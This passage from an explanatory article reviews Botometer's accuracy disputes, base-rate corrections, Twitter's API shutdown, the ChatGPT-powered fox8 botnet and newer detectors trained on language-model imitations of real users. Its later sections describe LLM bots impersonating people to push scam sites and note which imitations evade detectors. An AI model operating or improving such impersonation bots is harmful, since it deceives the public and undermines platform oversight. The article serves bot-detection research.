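Cresci and colleagues also accuse Gallwitz and Kreil of assuming that suspended accounts in the vaccine study were human, but Gallwitz and Kreil left the 11 missing accounts out of their calculation. They did assume that the missing accounts resembled the others when they extrapolated to about 190,000 misclassified people, but even if all 11 had been bots, 88% of the sample would still have been human. Dunn and colleagues had concluded that bots played a limited role in spreading criticism of vaccines, and these misclassifications, if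 anything, strengthen that conclusion.

### Why a count of flagged accounts misleads

When bots are rare, even a fairly good detector flags mostly humans. Suppose a tool catches 80% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of humans, and a researcher applies it to 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are bots. It would flag 80 bots and 990 humans, or 1,070 accounts. The researcher would report that 10.7% of the accounts are bots, when the true figure is 1%. Only 7.5% of the flagged accounts would be bots.

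Raising the threshold lowers the count and lowering it raises the count, so a researcher can obtain almost any figure. Gallwitz and Kreil argue that the whole method is circular. A classifier that makes as few errors as possible should label an account with features *x* as a bot only if

*p* · P(*x* | bot) > (1 − *p*) · P(*x* | human)

where *p* is the share of bots in the population. The best threshold depends on *p*, which is the very number that the researcher wants to measure.

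The argument defeats a raw count of flagged accounts, but a researcher can escape the circle by measuring the tool's errors. This requires labelling a random sample from the same population by hand, including accounts that the tool did not flag. The sample gives *d*, the share of bots that the tool flags, and *f*, its false positive rate. The flagged share *q* of the whole population is then

*q* = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*

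and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

In the example, the corrected estimate is (10.7 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 1%. A stricter threshold might catch 40% of bots and flag 1% of humans. It would flag 1.39% of the accounts, and (1.39 − 1) / (40 − 1) is again 1%. The threshold changes all three measured rates but not the corrected estimate. The correction can also be applied to real data from the mask study in the table. In that study's random sample of 500 accounts, Botometer flagged 5.8% and the researchers found no bots. The false positive rate was therefore also 5.8%, and the corrected estimate is zero.

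The correction works badly when bots are rare, because a small error in *f* can greatly change the estimate. If the researcher in the first example labelled 1,000 humans and found that the tool flagged 10% of them, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way. A false positive rate of 8% would imply that 3.8% of accounts were bots, while a rate of 12% would imply a negative number of bots. A random sample would also contain too few bots to measure *d* well. Using rates from another topic, language or year can introduce larger errors, and if *d* is close to *f*, the formula divides by a number close to zero.

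It also relies on correct labels. The annotators for version 2 often disagreed, and a bot that they mistook for a human is counted as a human. Gallwitz and Kreil checked only flagged accounts, which shows how many of those are human but gives neither *d* nor *f*. The Botometer team made no such correction to its estimate of 9% to 15%.

### The developers' advice and the cashtag study

In *Botometer 101*, Yang and colleagues accuse unnamed critics of choosing small groups of accounts that the tool often misclassifies and using them to dismiss all bot detection. The complaint applies more to tests on members of Congress or Nobel laureates than to samples drawn by a fixed rule from all the accounts the tool had flagged. Yang and colleagues also note that there is no agreed test for bots, and ask critics to publish their hand-labelled accounts so that developers can train better models.

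Yang and colleagues give much of the same practical advice as the critics. They advise researchers to score accounts soon after collecting tweets, because scores change and accounts disappear. Researchers who need a threshold should label some accounts from their own data and choose the value that best suits their purpose, or at least repeat the analysis with several values. Yang and colleagues also ask users not to cite Botometer scores in arguments as proof that other people are bots.

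Where possible, they prefer to compare the whole distribution of scores in two groups rather than count bots. They demonstrate this with 2,000 tweets for each of three cashtags: $SHIB and $FLOKI, for cryptocurrencies, and $AAPL, for Apple. After removing accounts that did not tweet in English, they compared the share of tweets from accounts that scored above a threshold.

At a threshold of 0.5, $SHIB had the largest share of tweets from likely bots, followed by $FLOKI and then $AAPL. At 0.7, $AAPL had the largest share and the two cryptocurrencies were statistically indistinguishable. Many of the cryptocurrency tweets came from accounts scoring around 0.6, which the higher threshold excluded, while $AAPL had more tweets from accounts scoring close to 1. In a test on the full distributions, both cryptocurrencies ranked above $AAPL.

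Yang and colleagues conclude that the cryptocurrency discussions showed more automated activity, but that the Apple discussion included more highly automated accounts. The scores do not support the second conclusion, because they do not measure how much of an account's posting is automated. The statistical tests also treated tweets as independent, although some accounts had posted many of them. One account produced a visible spike in the cryptocurrency scores by repeatedly posting the same advertisement. The comparison was only a demonstration, and nobody checked by hand which ranking was right.

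Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise against using distributions of Botometer scores to estimate how common bots are. The distributions differed in shape even between their groups of known humans, so a difference between two topics may reflect the kinds of people who discuss them. Comparing distributions avoids an arbitrary threshold, but researchers still need evidence that the tool makes similar errors in both groups.

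### Elon Musk's case against Twitter

In April 2022 Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for about $44 billion. In July he tried to withdraw, and Twitter sued him. In *Defendants’ Verified Counterclaims, Answer, and Affirmative Defenses to Plaintiff’s Verified Complaint*, Musk (2022) accused the company of misleading investors about fake accounts. Twitter had estimated that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users", roughly the accounts that logged in on a given day through a site or app that could show ads.

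Musk's experts ran Botometer on accounts that had publicly tweeted, retweeted or liked something in the first week of July, and classified 33% of them as false or spam. According to the filing, such accounts made up about 30% of daily users, so at least 10% of all daily users were false or spam (0.33 × 0.30), even if every other user was genuine.

That 10% is a minimum only if the tool classified the visible accounts correctly. Neither the paragraph with the 33% nor the footnote on Botometer gives a threshold or an error rate. Kai-Cheng Yang, who maintained the tool, told the BBC that the figure "doesn't mean anything", according to Silicon UK's *Expert Questions Musk Twitter Bot Figures Amidst Legal Battle*.

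Twitter (2022) replied that the visible accounts included many that it did not count as daily users and left out most of those it did. It added that Botometer applied different standards from its own and had rated Musk as very likely a bot earlier that year. According to Notebookcheck, his score had been 4 out of 5 and later fell to 1.2. One score cannot establish an error rate, but the difference in standards is a serious problem. Ferrara (2022), in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, distinguishes bots from spammers, fake followers, trolls and hacked accounts. Because a person can run a spam account by hand and a bot can be harmless, even a perfect bot detector would not give an accurate count of "false or spam" accounts.

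Twitter based its own estimate on human reviews of about 9,000 randomly chosen daily users each quarter, using both public and private data. A random sample of that size can place a figure of 5% within about half a percentage point if the reviewers judge each account correctly, though Musk ridiculed the daily sample of 100 accounts. The court never decided between the two estimates, because Musk completed the purchase in October 2022.

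### The dispute over benchmark datasets

In 2023 Chris Hays and colleagues shifted the argument from the detectors to the data used to train and test them. Zachary Schutzman, a team member, told Fast Company Middle East that they had downloaded a bot dataset, trained a simple model and reached about 99% accuracy. They first suspected a mistake, since complicated systems did no better. They concluded that researchers had collected the accounts in flawed ways that made the bots easy to recognise, so high accuracy on such datasets did not show that a detector would work elsewhere.

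Cresci and colleagues reply that the simple models relied on clues that would not exist in real use. One was whether Twitter had verified an account, which some data collectors had used to choose their human examples. They call it unfair to compare a model fitted to one dataset with a general detector, but accept that the exercise can expose biased data, which concedes a good part of the criticism. The same objection applies to BotometerLite's AUC of 0.99 on self-declared bots and verified accounts, because BotometerLite uses verification as a feature.

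Cresci and colleagues doubt that anyone could assemble an unbiased and complete set of bots, because operators hide their accounts and create them in groups with shared traits, and researchers do not know which groups they have missed. If this is right, researchers cannot use version 4's cross-validated AUC of 0.99 to work out how often the tool will be wrong on their own data. Cresci and colleagues therefore recommend that every study check a sample of predictions by hand and publish the accounts, scores and labels. Gallwitz and Kreil had also asked for the lists of accounts, but only Dunn's team gave them its data.

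The two sides disagree more about whether malicious social bots matter at all. Gallwitz and Kreil wrote that they had yet to see one credible example. Cresci and colleagues cite cases in which platforms removed malicious bots after researchers identified them, and others in which platforms independently removed accounts that largely matched researchers' findings. They also acknowledge that studies have reached different conclusions about how much bots contribute to spreading disinformation, and that few researchers have measured whether bots influence the people who see their posts.

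## From live Twitter scores to an archive and a Bluesky tool, 2023 to 2026

The full Botometer downloaded an account's data from Twitter each time someone requested a score, so it needed cheap access to Twitter's API. Twitter ended that access a few months after Elon Musk bought the company.

### The end of free access

On 2 February 2023 Twitter announced that it would close its free API a week later. It then changed its plans more than once, which three members of Congress complained about in a letter to Musk (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2023). On 8 February the company promised a limited free plan alongside a paid one, and on 17 February it postponed the launch without setting a new date. Researchers got no exemption. Twitter told developers in an email, quoted in Computing's *Twitter confirms*, that the paid plan would replace academic access too.

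The new plans opened on 29 March. The free one let programs post tweets but not read them, which made it useless for research.

| Plan | Price per month | Tweets a program could read per month |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | None |
| Basic | $100 | 10,000 |
| Enterprise, smallest | $42,000 | 50 million |
| Enterprise, middle | $125,000 | 100 million |
| Enterprise, largest | $210,000 | 200 million |

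Gizmodo reported the terms of the free and basic plans. Twitter did not publish its enterprise prices, but Wired had obtained them earlier in March. Social Media Today, which repeated Wired's figures, noted that Twitter's most expensive premium plan had previously cost $2,899 a month.

A full Botometer check needed up to 300 tweets. At 300 tweets per check, the basic plan would have covered 33 accounts a month, and the largest enterprise plan would have run out in less than three days at the tool's 2022 rate of about 250,000 queries a day.

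Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don’t forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing* (2023) reprints a 3 April open letter from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research. The coalition named Botometer and Hoaxy as public tools that free access had made possible. Researchers who answered its questionnaire listed more than 250 projects at risk, along with at least 76 longer-term efforts such as dashboards and software packages. Kai-Cheng Yang, who maintained Botometer, served on the coalition's committee to help affected researchers.

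The change also made older studies harder to check. As Bastos explains in *Transparent and Accountable Platforms with Open APIs* (2025), Twitter's terms did not let researchers share complete sets of tweets, so they shared the tweets' identification numbers, and other researchers used the API to download the tweets again. Once Twitter charged for reading tweets, anyone who wanted to inspect a published sample this way had to pay.

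### Botometer X, an archive of old scores

Twitter renamed itself X in July 2023, and the Indiana team's Twitter tool became Botometer X. The tool no longer calculates scores on request. According to OSoMe's software documentation, *Botometer X Python API*, it looks up scores that the team calculated with BotometerLite, its profile-only model, from data collected before June 2023.

In June 2024 the team released an API for looking up many scores at once. Users send a list of usernames or account ID numbers and do not need a developer account with X. Each result contains four items, as in the documentation's example for two of the group's own accounts:

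| Username | User ID | Bot score | Time of calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botometer | 2451308594 | 0.09 | 27 May 2023, 23:57 GMT |
| OSoMe_IU | 187521608 | 0.21 | 25 May 2023, 22:54 GMT |

The results leave out version 4's separate scores for types of bot and its Complete Automation Probability, so a user cannot see why an account scored high.

The time of calculation shows how old the evidence is. A lookup in 2026 shows how an account's profile compared with those of known bots in spring 2023 or earlier. An account created later has no score, which is not evidence that a person runs it. If the owner sold an account to a spammer in 2024, the archive would still return the score from before the sale, because the account keeps its ID number. Searching by username rather than ID number may also return a score for someone else's account, because people can change their usernames and others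 can then claim the old ones.

The archive is better suited to research on Twitter's past, but even there the scores and tweets may have different dates. A researcher studying tweets from 2020 might receive a score from May 2023, after the account had gained three more years of tweets and followers. The example returns only one score per account, so it can't show how an account changed. Researchers can use the timestamps to exclude scores calculated long after the tweets they are studying.

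Users may be able to get around the cut-off. According to *Botometer Pro Api*, an undated entry in Indiana University's data catalogue, they can also "calculate new botscores with data provided by the user". This is plausible, since BotometerLite, which CNetS announced in 2020, accepted historical data. But OSoMe documents only archive look-ups, and the function in its instructions takes usernames and ID numbers, not profile data. Researchers should confirm that the feature works before planning a study around it. They would also have to obtain current profiles from X themselves, and the scores would come from a 2020 model.

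### The fox8 botnet

Bots had also begun to write with language models, a problem for Botometer that free data would not have solved. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes a network that the two researchers found because its operator was careless. When ChatGPT refused a request, it often described itself as an AI language model, and some bots tweeted the refusal. Two Twitter users gave Yang and Menczer the idea of searching for the phrase "as an ai language model". They found it 12,226 times in tweets posted by 9,112 accounts from 1 October 2022 to 23 April 2023.

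Yang and Menczer inspected 100 of the accounts and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's output, so the phrase alone did not identify a bot. Some of the rest kept linking to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets. The owner had registered all three domains on 8 and 9 February 2023 and filled the sites with articles from real publishers. Pop-ups on the sites urged visitors to install suspicious software. Yang and Menczer collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three sites and named the network fox8, after one of them.

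The accounts looked like people interested in cryptocurrency. They posted selfies stolen from other websites, and most of the accounts were more than seven years old. On average, 26% of their posts were original tweets, 36% were replies and 38% were retweets or quotes. Each account followed about 13 others in the network. They replied to and retweeted one another to make their posts seem popular.

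Botometer version 4 rated nearly all of the botnet's accounts as human-like. At a threshold of 2.5 out of 5, its recall was close to zero for both the overall score and the scores for particular types of bot. Yang and Menczer point out that the team had trained the tool before ChatGPT's release, and that even experts could not easily classify these accounts one at a time. The accounts were much easier to recognise as a group, from their shared links and mutual follows, but Botometer scored each account separately. One botnet is not enough to estimate how often the tool would miss AI-powered bots in general. This one may have been easier to find than most, since a simple keyword filter would have removed the refusals that exposed it.

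Yang and Menczer then built a test set, Fox8-23, from the 1,140 bots and 1,140 human accounts drawn at random from four older collections, whose tweets predated ChatGPT by years. They tested whether software for recognising AI-written text could tell the bots from the humans, which Botometer could not do. GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave scores near zero even to tweets whose text revealed that ChatGPT had written them. OpenAI's classifier did better, reaching an F1 score of 0.84 when Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's tweets and chose the best threshold.

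That result did not hold up on ordinary accounts. Yang and Menczer applied the same threshold to 1,986 accounts from a random sample of tweets posted in May 2023, and it flagged 815 of them, or 41%. When they checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, only a few looked suspicious. Many had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the classifier gave scores above 60 out of 100 to "thank you" and "amen".

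### Botometer Blue

Bluesky is open to outside programs, much as Twitter once was. According to Bastos, its API treats almost everything except direct messages as public and lets anyone collect a live stream of the whole network's posts. On 28 October 2026 the Observatory on Social Media announced Botometer Blue, which fetches data from this API and gives each account two scores.

The bot score comes from a model that uses only profile data and is similar to one the group had used on Twitter. The announcement does not specify the features or the training data. Such a model may not transfer well, because follower counts and posting rates that were unusual on Twitter could be normal on a smaller network. BotometerLite had already done little better than guessing on one set of Italian-language Twitter accounts.

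The "slop score", named after a slang word for low-quality AI-generated material, estimates how closely an account's recent posts resemble those of AI-powered social bots. The two scores can easily conflict. A person who has a chatbot polish every post might get a high slop score, and a program that posts the same weather report every morning might get a low one. The Observatory on Social Media describes both scores as signals of automation and warns against treating them as a definitive classification.

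### Training a detector on imitations of real people

The slop score builds on *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026). Most earlier training sets contained text that a model had rephrased or written on request. The team wanted examples closer to what a malicious operator might post, so it had language models impersonate real users in real conversations.

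The study collected discussions from 20 Reddit communities and 16 public Telegram chats. The Reddit posts dated from October 2018 or earlier, before modern chatbots existed. From each community or chat, it sampled up to 200 people who had taken part in at least 15 discussions. One language model read up to ten of a person's older conversations and wrote a short profile, including topics the person liked and disliked. Another model received this profile and a more recent discussion the person had posted in, then wrote a replacement for the person's message at about the same length. In half of the conditions, this model also received the person's five most similar past discussions.

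Two models, Gemma 3n with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 235 billion, wrote the replacements with and without the past discussions, giving up to four imitations of each real message. The 263,594 pairs of human and AI messages, in 17 languages, therefore contain 73,521 different human messages by 6,326 people. The team also replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks in the AI text unless the person had used them, so that a detector could not rely on punctuation.

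Trokhymovych and colleagues fine-tuned three existing language models to tell the real messages from the imitations. They tested them on messages from people who were not in the training data, and then on Fox8-23, which none of the detectors had been trained on. To score an account, they averaged the scores of its messages. The table compares the fine-tuned models' AUCs with those of two earlier detectors.

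| Detector | Single message, team's own test data | Single message, Fox8-23 | Whole account, Fox8-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.969 | 0.714 | 0.972 |
| Gemma 3, fine-tuned | 0.964 | 0.722 | 0.941 |
| mBERT, fine-tuned | 0.961 | 0.720 | 0.989 |
| OSM-Det, trained on other data | 0.603 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| FastDetectGPT, no training on labelled examples | 0.681 | 0.543 | 0.672 |

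The new detectors beat the older ones in every column, but on single messages their AUC fell from about 0.97 to 0.72 when they were tested on the real botnet. The fox8 bots wrote on a different platform and apparently with a different model, ChatGPT. The labels may also have lowered the figure, because Fox8-23 labels accounts, not messages, and Yang and Menczer could not guarantee that ChatGPT had written everything the bots posted. A detector that correctly recognised a bot's copied or scripted tweet as not AI-written would be marked wrong.

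Averaging helps because errors on individual messages partly cancel out. Suppose that the scores of bot messages and human messages follow two bell curves of equal width, and that each message is independent of the others. If the AUC for one message is *A*, the AUC for an average of *n* messages is

Φ(√*n* · Φ⁻¹(*A*))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. With *A* = 0.72 and *n* = 20, this gives 0.995. The mBERT detector actually reached about 0.97 with 20 messages per account. Messages by one author are not independent, and somebody who writes stiffly may look a little like a chatbot in every post.

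The account-level figure of 0.989 is the best of three results on the same test. XLM-RoBERTa, which had the highest single-message AUC on the team's own data, reached 0.972. Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledge that Fox8-23 is a fairly easy test, because its bots revealed themselves and used the AI of early 2023. They warn that the detectors may struggle significantly with more advanced bots. Differences in subject and period could also have raised the scores, since the bots tweeted mostly about cryptocurrency in 2023 and the human tweets were years older. The training method reduces this risk, because each imitation replied to the same discussion as the real message.

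Other results suggest where the slop score might fail. For XLM-RoBERTa, the AUC on single messages was 0.99 for texts of more than 150 characters but 0.92 for those under 50. It was 0.986 when the imitating model was given only the person's profile, and 0.953 when it also had similar past discussions. The larger model's imitations were harder to detect than the smaller one's. The AUC was only 0.733 in Chinese, but above 0.93 in each of the other 16 languages. An operator with a stronger model and a few of somebody's old posts would be harder to catch, and Trokhymovych and colleagues expect to have to retrain the detectors regularly on text from newer models. They also write that nobody should ban accounts automatically based on the detectors, which can mistake real people for bots.

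None of these figures measures Botometer Blue's performance. The research used no Bluesky posts, and the Observatory on Social Media states only that the slop score's algorithm builds on that research. The announcement gives no accuracy figures for either score, and no outside test of the tool appears to have been published by early December 2026, about five weeks after its launch. The AUCs also do not show how many real people a given threshold would flag, and OpenAI's classifier failed on that measure in 2023. Outside researchers can study part of the method because Trokhymovych and colleagues released their mBERT detector, although they withheld the messages to protect the writers' privacy.
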